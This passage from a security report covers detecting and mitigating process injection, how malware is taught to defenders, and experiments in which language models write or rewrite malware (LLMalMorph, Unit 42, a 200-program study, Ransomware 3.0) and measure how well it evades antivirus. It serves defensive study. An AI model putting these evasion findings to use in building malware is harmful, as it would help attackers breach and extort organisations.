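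The cause is again that malicious accesses are rare. Before any alert, the odds that a given access is malicious are 1 to 9,999. A malicious access is 990 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger the detector (0.99 divided by 0.001), so an alert multiplies the odds by 990, to about 1 to 10.

Catching all 10 malicious accesses would raise the share of alerts that are malicious only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to nearly 17%. This is why people who write detection rules spend so much effort filtering out harmless activity.

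Context can filter out many more false alerts. Suppose the software also checks whether, within a few minutes of the access, the host contacted an internet address new to the organisation, and that this is true of 80% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. If the software raises an alert only when both conditions hold, about 8 true alerts and 2 false ones remain each day, so about 80% are real.

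With the second check, the organisation misses about two malicious accesses a day, whereas the first detector alone missed one every ten days. It could avoid the extra misses by keeping all 110 alerts and using the second check to decide which ones an analyst sees first.

The calculation also assumes that the second check fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose half of the false alerts come from a remote-support tool that opens other processes and contacts new addresses all day. About 51 false alerts would then pass the second check, and only 13% of the remaining alerts would be real. Identifying the support tool and treating its normal behaviour as expected would help more in that case. Red Canary, for example, advises organisations to establish which programs routinely access LSASS and to treat any others as suspicious.

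Real monitoring involves similar proportions. Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company's software generated 419 million leads from 1,700 organisations. Automatic processing reduced these to 8.5 million potentially malicious events, and the company confirmed about 110,000 threats. That is one confirmed threat for about every 3,800 leads, or every 77 potentially malicious events. The figures show how much filtering takes place before the company confirms a threat, but they do not give a false-positive rate, because they cover every kind of attack and one threat can produce many leads.

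Independent testing suggests that many products still don't handle injection reliably. To pass AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026), a product had to prevent or detect at least two-thirds of the scenarios with no false positives. The Austrian testing organisation varied the injection method, the type of file and the host process, and ran the scenarios on a fully updated Windows system under an ordinary user account. Many vendors took part, but very few products passed. AV-Comparatives does not name the products that failed or publish their scores, so a buyer cannot tell whether they missed too many injections or raised false alarms.

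### Mitigations

Red Canary sees no easy way to block all forms of process injection, because Windows includes the capability by design. Security vendors also have to avoid rules so broad that they break debuggers, browsers and other useful software. The documented mitigations therefore restrict particular injection methods.

MITRE ATT&CK lists two mitigations for the technique as a whole: blocking behaviour typical of injection and controlling privileged accounts. Security software can do the first by watching for characteristic sequences of actions. Windows also has an optional rule that stops Microsoft Office programs from injecting code into other processes. The rule causes little disruption, because Office programs rarely have a good reason to inject code, and it closes off a common route for malicious documents. As an example of the second, a Linux administrator can allow only privileged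 users to use the debugging function that some injections rely on, though this inconveniences programmers somewhat. Additional security modules can limit what each program may do to others.

Application control allows only approved programs to run, so it can block malware before it can inject code into another process. This control needs a lot of upkeep in an organisation whose staff often install new software, and it helps less if the attacker starts from inside an approved program.

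Windows can also protect LSASS so that ordinary processes cannot read its memory or load code into it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes how processor features can stop an attacker with kernel access from turning this protection off. Protecting LSASS helps prevent credential theft, but it does not protect a browser or Notepad.

The Center also links T1055 to 12 general security controls, including fixing flaws promptly, separating duties and giving each account only the permissions it needs. These controls limit what an attacker can do before and after injection. For example, if a program runs with few permissions, code injected into it also has few.

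### How common process injection is

Published figures range from "the most common technique" to "outside the top ten", largely because they count different things.

Di Pietro and colleagues made the most careful academic measurement of how often malware attempts process injection. They began with 334,885 Windows malware files from 2017 to 2023, removed near-duplicates and limited each malware family to 5% of any year's sample, which left 56,340 files. They ran each file for four minutes on a simulated Windows 7 computer, and 9,314 of them (16.5%) attempted at least one injection.

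The yearly share of samples that injected code ranged from 10.7% in 2020 to 29.1% in 2022, but much of the apparent rise comes from a change of source. Samples up to 2021 came from one collection and later ones from another. When the researchers tested additional 2021 samples from the second collection, 31.6% injected code, compared with 11.0% of the 2021 samples from the first. They think the first collection contains more files that are only one component of an attack, or that may not be malware at all. The data therefore cannot show whether injection became more common after 2021.

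The 16.5% includes passive injection, which ATT&CK's definition excludes. Without it, the overall figure would be no lower than 15.1%, but the figure for 2021 could fall from 11.0% to 6.5%.

However, the true share is probably higher than measured, because some malware stays idle when it detects a test machine. When the researchers repeated the 2019 tests with simpler monitoring that was not hidden, the share of samples that injected code dropped from 11.8% to 6.2%. Some samples presumably detected the better-hidden system too.

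Red Canary counts confirmed threats at its customers instead of malware files. Its *process injection primer* reported that injection appeared in 17% of the threats the company analysed in 2019 and affected 35% of its customers, which it attributed partly to how broad the ATT&CK entry was. Injection ranked sixth among all techniques in the company's *2021 Threat Detection Report*. It is not in the top ten in the *2026 Threat Detection Report*, which draws on 110,000 confirmed threats from 2025.

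Attackers have not necessarily given up injection, which can become a smaller share of all threats while remaining just as common in Windows malware. Four of the ten techniques on the 2025 list concern cloud accounts, cloud storage or email rules, where an attacker may never run any code on the victim's computer. Red Canary has expanded its monitoring of such systems in recent years. It also tries to stop intrusions early, so techniques that attackers use later will appear less often in its data.

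Infosecurity Magazine's *"Digital Parasite" Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion* reports a contrasting figure from Picus Security, which sells simulated attacks for testing defences. The company analysed over 1.1 million malicious files from 2025 and found injection in 30% of them, more than any other technique for the third year in a row. This is close to the 29.1% and 31.6% that Di Pietro and colleagues found in their second collection, although the two studies used different samples and methods. Between a fifth and a third seems a reasonable estimate for Windows malware that professionals have confirmed as malicious, but the share is likely to be much smaller for intrusions of every kind.

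Process injection was once used mostly by capable attackers. Red Canary attributes its spread partly to widely available attack toolkits that perform it for their users. This affects how much uplift a language model could provide, since an attacker can already perform ordinary process injection without writing any code.

The academic data also contain some evidence of what happens after researchers publish a technique. The Early Bird method appeared in 161 of the injecting samples from 2017 and in only three from all later years. Security companies described it publicly in 2018, and Di Pietro and colleagues suggest that security products then began to detect it. Researchers have also published working demonstrations of process doppelgänging and extra window memory injection, yet hardly any malware in the study used them. However, Di Pietro and colleagues suspect that the many detailed articles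 on injecting whole programs encouraged attackers to switch to those methods. All of this is inference from timing, and a single criminal campaign that ended in 2017 could alone explain the Early Bird figures.

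## How malware is taught to defenders

Defenders also learn from the detailed articles on injection that may have helped attackers. How much more a trainee needs to learn depends on the job.

### What defenders have to be able to do

A malware analyst works out what a captured sample does. According to Lee, the analyst usually identifies the file's format, examines the code without running it, then runs it in a test environment, going back and forth between the last two steps as needed. An organisation can use the findings to decide what to block and to identify which of its machines are infected, and the coding style may suggest who wrote the malware. Analysts spend much of their effort getting past code whose only purpose is to resist analysis.

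People who write detection rules work mainly from telemetry and may never open a malicious file. They need to know what traces a technique leaves, which harmless programs leave the same traces, and how many false alarms a rule change will cause.

An incident responder establishes what happened on a network, how far it spread and what to do about it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reproduces a version of the NICE Framework, NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, that lists 23 skills for this role. Six of them cover identifying, capturing, containing, reporting and analysing malware and protecting a network against it, but none covers writing it. According to CISA's *Knowledge of malware analysis tools and techniques*, specialists in digital forensics and threat analysis also need to know about malware analysis.

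Courses often cover polymorphism and injection because a trainee who doesn't know about them can follow a sensible procedure and get the wrong answer. A responder who searches a network for one sample's hash will find no other copies of a polymorphic program, and may report that only one machine was infected. If malware has injected its code into a browser process, the responder may check the browser's file, find it genuine and close the alert. An analyst has to unpack the code before reading it, then follow it into the other process.

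In a Georgia Tech course on malware analysis, students work in pairs on labs covering code injection, polymorphic techniques and unpacking. SANS's *FOR610*, a commercial course, has 48 hands-on labs and ends with a competition in which students analyse real malware. Its syllabus covers unpacking and code injection in the same section.

### Descriptions and recordings

A written description, such as a textbook chapter or an ATT&CK entry, explains how a technique works and why attackers use it. It costs little and can't infect anything. But it doesn't give defenders practice in finding the technique among thousands of harmless events, and it can go out of date, as the textbook account of process hollowing did. A description detailed enough to follow as instructions can also help an attacker.

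Defenders can practise on recorded telemetry. *The Security Datasets*, by Rodriguez and Rodriguez, offers free recordings of attacks so that analysts can test their skills and detection rules on real data. The recordings also contain harmless events from the same period, according to MSTICPy's *Open Threat Research Security Datasets data provider and browser*, the manual for a tool that reads them. Because a recording is only a log, a trainee can run a new rule over it, see what the rule misses, change it and try again without any risk of malware escaping.

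A trainee working from a recorded attack can't look for evidence that nobody recorded, or see how the attacker would have reacted to being blocked. A recording also contains far less harmless activity than a company produces. The dataset in Cyber Science Lab's *Windows APT 2025* (2026) has about 102,000 log records from 36 imitated attacks, or roughly 2,800 per attack. A rule that wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000 would raise about three false alarms on one of these recordings, which seems tolerable, but about 10,000 a day at a company that collects ten million records daily.

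### The EICAR test file

Customers often ask antivirus researchers for viruses to check that their software works or to show colleagues what an alert looks like. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), compares using a real virus for this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR instead distributes a file that contains no viral code but that most products report as if it were a virus. If the file runs, it only displays a message identifying itself.

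*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from AMTSO, an association that sets standards for antivirus tests, explains that testers can use the file to check whether a product is installed and active, what messages the user sees, and whether the administrator is notified. They can't use the file to check whether the product would detect any real virus.

Defenders also learn nothing about polymorphism or injection from the test file. People have suggested encrypting it or adding polymorphic code to it, and some have used altered versions to compare products. The results mean very little, because an altered file no longer meets the definition of the test file and does nothing malicious, so a product has no reason to detect it.

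A worm writer once put the EICAR test file's text at the start of a worm, and many antivirus products reported the worm as the harmless test. EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the test file's definition in 2003 to prevent this.

### Controlled imitations

A controlled imitation performs one step of an attack on a machine set aside for the purpose. Atomic Red Team is a free library of such tests, arranged by ATT&CK technique, and includes a set for process injection. According to Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* (2024), the library's main aim is to find out whether an organisation's monitoring produces telemetry that would help identify an attacker. A team may discover that its software does not record the relevant event at all, which it could not have learned from a description or somebody else's recording.

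The safeguards are mostly procedural. Atomic Red Team's *Getting started* tells users to get the system owner's permission, use a test machine that resembles the organisation's real ones, and reverse any changes afterwards. Someone who skips these steps could disrupt a working system or set off a real investigation.

A detector may be working as intended even if a test raises no alert. Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team FAQ* (2025) explains that the company's detectors often also require suspicious surrounding activity, such as an unusual chain of programs leading up to the event, which an isolated test may lack. A team that loosened its rules until every test triggered an alert would probably get many more false alarms. The tests also don't replace a red team exercise, in which specialists play the attacker and the defenders investigate and respond.

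According to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), some testers in the 1990s graded antivirus products on the output of a commercial virus simulator. The simulator produced harmless files containing fragments of viruses. Scanners had no reason to detect these files, but companies had to add detection for them to avoid poor scores. AMTSO considers it debatable whether simulated malware can ever behave realistically enough for detection testing without being malware.

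The difficulty is smaller for process injection. A test that actually places harmless code in another process is a working example of the technique and produces much the same telemetry as malicious injection. However, it shows only one step of an attack, so it does not teach a trainee how an attacker would reach that step or what would follow.

### Disarmed samples and research datasets

A disarmed sample is real malware altered so that it will not run. In December 2020 the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released a dataset containing 9.9 million disarmed samples, along with measurements and labels for almost 20 million malicious and harmless Windows files. Harang and Rudd (2020) explain in *SOREL-20M* that researchers had mostly tested their detectors on private collections, which made the results hard to compare. The dataset's test portion covers about 2.8 million harmless files,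 so a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them makes about 280 errors, which is enough to estimate the rate fairly well.

Students can use disarmed samples to practise static analysis or train a detector, but they can't watch the malware unpack itself or inject code. Sophos and ReversingLabs also withheld the harmless files themselves because of possible intellectual property problems. A student who invents a new way of measuring files can therefore test how much malware it catches, but needs another source of harmless programs to count false positives.

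In *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), Sophos AI concedes that a skilled attacker might restore some samples or learn from them. It argues that this would take knowledge, skill and time, and that attackers have easier sources. The malware had also been in circulation for some time, so Sophos expected antivirus products to recognise most of it and the servers it contacted to be gone already.

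This argument about uplift is persuasive for old malware, but it applies less well to newly written code, which antivirus companies have had no chance to study.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements, labels and hashes for 3.2 million files that appeared between September 2023 and December 2024, but not the files themselves. People with an access key can download the originals from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that none of those products detected at first. These are useful examples of difficult cases, though they include only malware that several products eventually caught.

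### Live samples in an isolated laboratory

A live sample lets a student practise nearly all of an analyst's work, including analysing malware that stays idle when it detects a test machine. The student can see the decrypted body appear in memory and follow injected code into the host process. But the sample is a finished product, so the student has to infer why the author built it that way. If the attacker's server is gone, the later stages of the attack may never arrive.

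The main danger is that the malware will escape the laboratory. Lee describes laboratories in which a gateway inspects each connection and allows, blocks or redirects it, so that the malware can communicate without attacking anyone. A laboratory that shares samples should also protect the identity of the organisations whose machines were infected, and should not give samples to unknown parties or to anyone who cannot analyse them safely.

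### The Calgary course

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write malware. Fisher (2003) reported in *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* that the university billed it as the first of its kind in Canada. Expected enrolment was sixteen fourth-year students, according to IT World Canada. Some American and European universities already taught the subject, according to ITBusiness.ca, but Calgary's assignments would involve creating malware under controlled conditions. The course also covered countermeasures, law and ethics.

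Two groups of antivirus professionals condemned the University of Calgary's virus-writing course in a joint statement, which eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy* quoted. They argued that people can understand how viruses work without writing new ones, and that the internet already held enough viruses to dissect. Graham Cluley of Sophos told Times Higher Education that everyone in the antivirus community thought the course was "an appalling idea" (*PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'*, 2003). Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, mention a public letter with more than 160 signatures from the industry. According to a newsletter item, *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003), some companies said they would not hire people who had taken such a course.

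In 2003, Sophos objected to creating new malware. Its later release of disarmed samples is consistent with that position because the samples were existing malware.

John Aycock, who taught the course, thought that learning to write a virus was a necessary step towards stopping one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) reported his view and strongly disagreed with it. A reader wrote to Virus Bulletin to defend Aycock and predicted that such criticism would probably force him to stop. The university went ahead with the course that autumn.

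*Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the precautions for a university course. Aycock and Barker reasoned that a secure room was no use if a student did the work somewhere else, so they added legal, ethical and social safeguards to the technical ones. Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they could enter the laboratory. They also had to sign an agreement drafted by the university's lawyers. They worked in pairs, and neither partner could log in without the other, so misuse would have required both to cooperate.

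The laboratory was a locked brick room with cameras and no network connection to the outside. Students could not take phones or disks past a strip of coloured tape on the floor. They wrote and ran their code inside simulated computers, and every malicious program had to contain a mechanism to stop it from working outside the laboratory or after December 2003. When the course ended, technicians wiped the drives.

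Outside specialists reviewed the plans, among them Fred Cohen, who had proved that no virus detector is always right. Aycock and Barker had intended to let students bring disks in but not take them out, and dropped the idea after the reviewers criticized it. They admitted that they had no dependable way to reach antivirus companies quickly if something escaped, and that they had not measured whether the non-technical safeguards worked.

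In 2005 Calgary added spam and spyware to its teaching. Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) quotes Aycock as saying that students should learn how such programs are created and how they spread. The reaction was friendlier this time. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reports that the head of SurfControl, a filtering company, would prefer to hire engineers who already knew how spam worked.

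### The Sonoma course

George Ledin, of Sonoma State University in California, argued in a 2005 essay that computer science students should study circulating malware and write their own. In *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, Schneier quotes Ledin's comparison with surgeons, who need clinical experience as well as books. Ledin taught such a course in spring 2007.

Accounts of the students' work conflict. Schneier wrote that nobody produced a virus as a class project and that no new malware escaped. The following year, Virus Bulletin's *Malware writing teacher revives old rows* (2008), drawing on a Newsweek article, said students were learning to write viruses, spambots and keyloggers, which record what a person types. It also said Ledin's classes focused on avoiding detection by security software. The two accounts may describe different years.

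Ledin took his students' success against antivirus products as evidence that the products did not work. Ford and Allen replied that researchers already knew the limits of signatures and did not need new malware to demonstrate them. Their reply seems right, given how much antivirus companies had published about those limits since the 1990s.

Ledin also rejected the charge that he was training criminals. "The virus writers don't need me," he told InternetNews.com, as quoted in Datamation's *Malware How Tos Part of Computer Science Class*. That is a fair point about people who already write viruses, but it doesn't address students who would not have learned to write them without the class.

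The course's ethics adviser was the philosopher John Sullins. His 2014 paper, *A Case Study in Malware Research Ethics Education*, describes teaching students a professional code of ethics, the main ethical theories and the habit of examining their own motives. He worried that people who train themselves to think like criminals might become worse at moral reasoning, and wanted students to learn to keep the two kinds of thinking separate. Teachers assessed the ethics component through discussion, written reflection and exams.

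Some academic critics were willing to allow such courses. *Let's Teach Malware When It's Ready*, in Communications of the ACM, accepted malware as an elective but opposed making it compulsory, as Ledin wanted, on the grounds that an undergraduate degree should teach students how to think. Sonoma State University's *Professor George Ledin* page still listed his security and malware course in spring 2018, with a textbook by Aycock among the readings.

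### Whether writing malware improves learning

Ford and Allen taught a malware course at the Florida Institute of Technology. Students had to promise not to write malware. The textbook was by Péter Ször, who co-wrote *Hunting For Metamorphic*. Students experimented with harmless programs that shared some feature with malware, such as one that intercepted the operating system's functions to show how malware can hide. They also used simulations to study how malware spreads.

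The two teachers reported good exam results and no incidents. They accepted that writing live malware probably has some educational benefit, because students learn more when a subject excites them, and that their own approach made the material harder to present engagingly. But they thought the problems outweighed the benefit, and that students could understand a virus without having written one.

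In 2008 they knew of no study that had tried to measure how well different ways of teaching malware worked. The accounts from Calgary, Sonoma and Florida provide little evidence on the question. Aycock and Barker left teaching methods out of their paper, and Sullins describes how teachers assessed students but gives no results. The Florida exam results show that students can do well without writing malware, but not whether the same students would have done better by writing it. An exam also may not predict how well someone handles an unfamiliar sample at work.

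Ford and Allen found no sign of immediate damage from Aycock's classes, which is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. If sixteen students took the first course and none caused an incident, the risk could still have been as high as 17% per student. At that rate, a class of sixteen would avoid any incident about one time in twenty.

A fair test would randomly assign students to write malware or to study it in another way for the same number of hours, then give both groups the same unfamiliar samples and telemetry to analyse. It would need far more students than one course usually has. Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 12 points. With eight students in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference between the groups' average marks. For the same chance of detecting a 6-point difference, they would need about 64 students in each group.

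The researchers would also need a third group that received finished malware to study. Ledin argued that students learn by programming. A student who gets working code from a teacher or a language model has not programmed it.

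## What experiments show about malware written by language models

"AI-generated polymorphic malware" can mean three things. A language model can write new malware from a description. It can rewrite existing malware, which requires a copy of the source code. Or the malware can contact a model while it runs and execute the code it receives, which requires a connection from the victim's machine to the model. An experiment on one is weak evidence about the others, because the attacker needs different resources for each and the defender sees different traces.

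### BlackMamba and its critics

In March 2023 the security company HYAS demonstrated BlackMamba, a keylogger that obtained new keylogging code from a language model each time it ran. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) reported that HYAS had tested it against one "industry leading" EDR product, which HYAS did not name, and that the product often raised no alerts. HYAS called malware of this kind "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions".

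Field Effect's *The brass tacks of AI and cybersecurity* is the most detailed criticism. The company, which sells its own endpoint monitoring, asked whether the tested product was fully licensed, up to date and running with all its features. It also asked whether anyone had checked the telemetry on the product's central server, since an EDR product doesn't show an alert on the machine for everything it detects.

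The most important question it raised was whether HYAS had tried the hand-written keylogger against the same product. If the product missed that version too, it did not recognise this way of recording keystrokes, and the model contributed nothing to the evasion. If the product caught the hand-written version but missed the generated ones, the model contributed to the evasion. Without the comparison, the BlackMamba result fits either explanation.

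Field Effect also argued that changing the code should do little to prevent detection. A program can record keystrokes in only a limited number of ways, and each leaves traces in the operating system whatever the surrounding code looks like. BlackMamba would also have left some traces that an ordinary keylogger does not, such as network traffic to the model's provider.

This is a good argument about detectors that look for techniques, but Field Effect published no test. It also admitted that legitimate software uses many of the same techniques, which makes an effective EDR product hard to write. Many products did poorly in AV-Comparatives' injection test, which suggests that security software can fail to act on the traces even when they exist. Field Effect's prediction that AI would have "little to no impact on malware detectability" for the foreseeable future therefore went further than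 its evidence.

In 2024, it was unclear whether models could write working malware without much help. In *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a paper from the Alan Turing Institute, Mercer and Watson (2024) saw no noticeable rise in new malware since GPT-4's release in March 2023. They thought polymorphic malware made by models might follow if models learned to write effective code on their own, which models have since done in laboratory tests.

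### Rewriting existing malware

In December 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also thought that models struggled to write malware from scratch. The team therefore tested whether a model could disguise existing malware in *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. It had the model rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript scripts and discarded any rewritten script whose behaviour had changed.

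Unit 42's own static detector reclassified 88% of the rewritten scripts from malicious to harmless. In one example, 13 products on VirusTotal had flagged a phishing script, and none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. The 88% is close to a worst case for the detector, because the researchers could query it without limit while rewriting the scripts. An attacker usually has less access to the detector on a victim's network.

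The team then used the same method for defence. It took phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, produced 10,000 rewritten versions and added them to the detector's training data. The detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. Testing on later scripts makes this result more convincing because the detector had to handle changes that real attackers had made. Unit 42 does not report whether false positives also rose.

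*LLMalMorph* (2025), by Akil, Li and colleagues, applied rewriting to larger programs. The researchers used Codestral, an open model with 22 billion parameters, to produce 618 variants from the source code of ten Windows malware programs, including ransomware and password stealers. They submitted the originals and the variants to VirusTotal and a similar service. On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than the original program.

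The reduction varied widely, as six of the ten programs show. The last column covers only variants with a lower detection rate than the original.

| Program | VirusTotal scanners that flagged the original | Average for the variants | Less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83% | 72% | 67% |
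| Fungus | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Conti | 65% | 64% | 20% |

On a service with about 70 scanners, a fall in the detection rate from 77% to 65% means that roughly 45 products flag the average variant instead of 54. Whether this matters to an organisation depends on whether its own product is among the nine that no longer flag it. Most of the scanners relied on signatures and other static analysis, so the figures do not show what the same companies' products would have done once the program ran.

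The researchers counted a variant as working if it preserved at least 96% of the original program's sequence of requests to the operating system. Across the ten programs, the share of less-detected variants that met this standard ranged from 20% to 86%, and it was below half for five of them. This changes the meaning of the 73% figure, because when a variant no longer does anything harmful, a scanner that stops flagging it has not made a mistake and the attacker has gained nothing.

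The study also reports success rates of up to 91% in evading a machine-learning detector, but the evidence for these is limited. The researchers tried three such detectors. Two flagged none of the ten original programs, and the third flagged four. The 91% is for variants of one of those four programs, made with one of six kinds of rewriting, and is consistent with 10 of 11 variants evading detection. Variants of the same program made with four of the other kinds never evaded the detector.

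The model could not produce the variants without help. One of the researchers, an expert in producing malware for tests, spent 13.67 hours correcting errors so that the variants would compile, an average of about 80 seconds per variant. Such corrections take little time for someone who already knows Windows programming, but they would be an obstacle for someone who does not. The average is also lower because many variants were successive versions of one program and inherited earlier corrections.

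The best way to measure uplift is to compare the model with a tool that attackers could use anyway. The researchers ran four of the samples through Malguise, an existing program that alters malware without a language model. On VirusTotal, the model's variants had a slightly higher detection rate than Malguise's version for one program and a lower rate for the other three, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The comparison is rough because Malguise made only one version of each program, but it suggests that in 2025 this model offered a modest improvement on older methods.

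### A measurement of 200 programs

By 2026, models could write complete programs of this kind from a description. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results differ when a model writes the same program repeatedly. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, to write a simulated data thief in Lua, a small scripting language. One part of the program found files, one encrypted them, one sent them to a server, and a fourth joined the other three. Everything ran in an isolated test environment with invented files and an imitation server.

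The model wrote the program 200 times. For the first 100, the researchers gave it only a description of what the code should do. For the other 100, they also told it to make each version different from the earlier ones. They counted only programs that passed tests, so broken code did not inflate the results. The researchers call all of this variation polymorphism, although they acknowledge that much of it is closer to metamorphic code.

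The score for each pair of programs is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and changes that would turn the structure of one into that of the other, divided by the size of the larger program. Two programs with the same structure score 0, and the maximum is 1. The table gives the average over all pairs.

| Part of the program | Description only | Variety requested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
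| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending them | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Joining the parts | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The model produced most of this variety without being asked. Asking for differences raised the averages for the first three parts only slightly. It had a large effect only on the part that joins the others, which had been almost the same every time. It also removed near-duplicates. Any two of the 100 encryption routines in the second set differed by at least 0.26.

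Hortea and colleagues then tested whether software could sort the versions into families, as antivirus companies do with new samples. They used a method that groups programs that closely resemble many others and leaves out isolated ones. When they had requested variety, it left out 88% to 93% of the versions of three parts of the malware, but only 2% of the versions of the part that sends files.

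These percentages depend heavily on how close two programs have to be to count as neighbours. The researchers set this limit separately for each test, using a standard formula. For the sending part, the limit was 0.05 in the first set of programs and 0.35 in the second, and the share of programs left out fell from 81% to 2%, although the average distance between programs had hardly changed. The results show that this way of grouping malware can fail on model-written code, but a defender who chose other limits could get very different figures.

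A second comparison used a model trained on code to convert each program into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning more than its layout. For three of the four parts, all 100 deliberately varied versions fell into a single group. Hortea and colleagues consider this a danger because the method cannot distinguish the variants, but a defender usually wants variants of the same malware grouped together. The group is useful if harmless programs stay out of it, which the study did not test because it compared the malicious programs only with one another.

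### One signature for every version

The researchers also looked for short code sequences that many versions shared, as an analyst would when writing an ordinary signature. They excluded sequences made entirely of common Lua vocabulary, since those would match harmless programs too. For both the sending and joining parts, a single sequence appeared in all 100 versions. The other two parts needed at most three signatures each. Every complete program contains all four parts, so one signature was enough to detect every version.

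This is compatible with the large differences in structure, because the distance is an average over the whole program, while a signature needs only one constant stretch. Letters on different subjects have little text in common, but a shared letterhead is enough to identify the sender. Conversely, changing "dog" to "cog" leaves the fox sentence almost the same but defeats a signature that includes the last word. Structural distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a scanner will detect a program.

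The perfect detection rate may not hold for programs with a different design. The constant sequences came largely from the places where the four parts connect, and the researchers' design fixed many details of those connections in advance.

They also chose the signatures from the same programs they used to test them. If they had fixed a signature beforehand and it had then matched all 100 new versions, its true miss rate would probably be below 3%. That estimate doesn't apply to a signature chosen because it matched the test programs. A fairer test would derive the signature from half of the versions, try it on the other half, and run it on a large collection of harmless Lua programs to count false positives.

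In practice, defenders also start with fewer samples than Hortea and colleagues, who had 100 to compare. The researchers suggest that a signature from one captured program could detect the rest. It could if the analyst picked the right part of the program, but someone with a single sample cannot see which parts stay constant.

The study covered one model and one language and used only static analysis. Lua programs often circulate as readable text, so a scanner can search the text the model wrote. Programs in languages such as C go through a compiler first, which can remove some differences between versions and add others.

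### What the versions cost

Hortea and colleagues report that each validated program cost $0.41 in the first set and $0.73 in the second. These figures assume a discount for text that the provider has already processed. Without it, they are $0.44 and $1.16. They cover the calls that wrote code but exclude the calls that wrote tests and the researchers' time. On the first attempt, 79 of the first 100 programs and 63 of the second 100 passed every test.

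These prices are low, but after Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine in 1992, a virus author could produce each additional varied copy for free. By comparison, 10,000 of the deliberately varied programs would cost about $7,300 even at the discounted price. A model saves an attacker the work of writing an engine, but the saving is much smaller for an attacker who can already use an existing engine or packing service.

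An attacker could avoid the charges by running a free model on their own computer, so the researchers tested seven such models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the file-finding part alone. Five never produced a working version. The largest produced 126 working versions in 2,480 attempts (5.1%). Its programs varied more than Claude's by the numerical measures, but the researchers found stray English sentences and calls to nonexistent functions in them, and concluded that errors caused the variety.

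Somewhat larger open models do much better. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write malicious PowerShell scripts. The models were not accurate enough as released, but they could reproduce much of what real malware does after the researchers trained them further on 1,944 malicious scripts and commands. The failure of the small models is therefore weak evidence about larger open models, especially ones that an attacker has trained on malware.

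### What tests of behaviour add

Pianese and colleagues also ran the generated scripts, which Hortea and colleagues did only to check that theirs worked. For each real sample in their test set, a model wrote its own version from a description of what the malware did. The researchers ran both versions on a simulated Windows computer and applied 198 public detection rules to the recorded activity. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of rules that both versions triggered by the number that at least one triggered. If the real script triggers six rules and the generated one triggers five of those and no others, the overlap is 5/6, or 83%.

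The median overlap was 84.5%, and in 48.4% of cases the generated script and the original triggered exactly the same rules, although their text often differed considerably. This supports Field Effect's argument about BlackMamba, since rules written for existing malware also matched most of the same actions in new code.

The descriptions guaranteed some of the agreement, because they set out the original's actions step by step. The researchers had also turned off the computer's security features so that the scripts could run. The experiment therefore shows that the telemetry contained the evidence. It does not show whether a security product would have stopped the scripts, or how many harmless scripts would have triggered the same rules.

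Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, studied malware that calls a language model while it runs. Their prototype used two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the security company ESET announced the prototype as the first AI-powered ransomware and learned two days later that it came from a university laboratory.

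No two pieces of generated code were identical, even when the model received the same request on the same machine. The code did not always work, and the larger model often refused one step, reading the contents of sensitive files. That step succeeded in 10% to 40% of the larger model's runs, depending on the machine, and in at least 90% of the smaller model's. The program usually continued when this step failed.

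Detailed recordings by Raz and colleagues of one run on the simulated server showed little processor or disk use, and none of the mass file changes that behavioural detection often uses to recognise ransomware. But the program had encrypted only nine files. A hand-written program that changed nine files would leave similarly little evidence, so the result does not show that varied code hides behaviour. The calls to the model were visible as network traffic. The researchers suggest that defenders monitor access to sensitive files, plant decoy files and control which programs may connect to a model.

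None of these studies tested a range of current EDR products against both model-written and hand-written malware. The 200 programs from Hortea and colleagues would suit such a test because they all do the same job of reading many files, encrypting them and sending them to a server. Backup tools also do this, which would make the test difficult. Researchers would have to run such harmless programs alongside the malware and compare products at the same false-positive rate, as Kaya and colleagues did.

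Such a test should also report whether a product that misses one version also misses the others. Suppose a product detects 49% of versions and an attacker sends ten different ones to the same company. If each detection is independent of the others, the product will almost certainly catch at least one version, and the alert may lead staff to the rest. If all ten behave alike, the product may well catch all of them or none, and the chance of any warning stays near 49%. Making the versions differ in behaviour as well as code could therefore work against the attacker.

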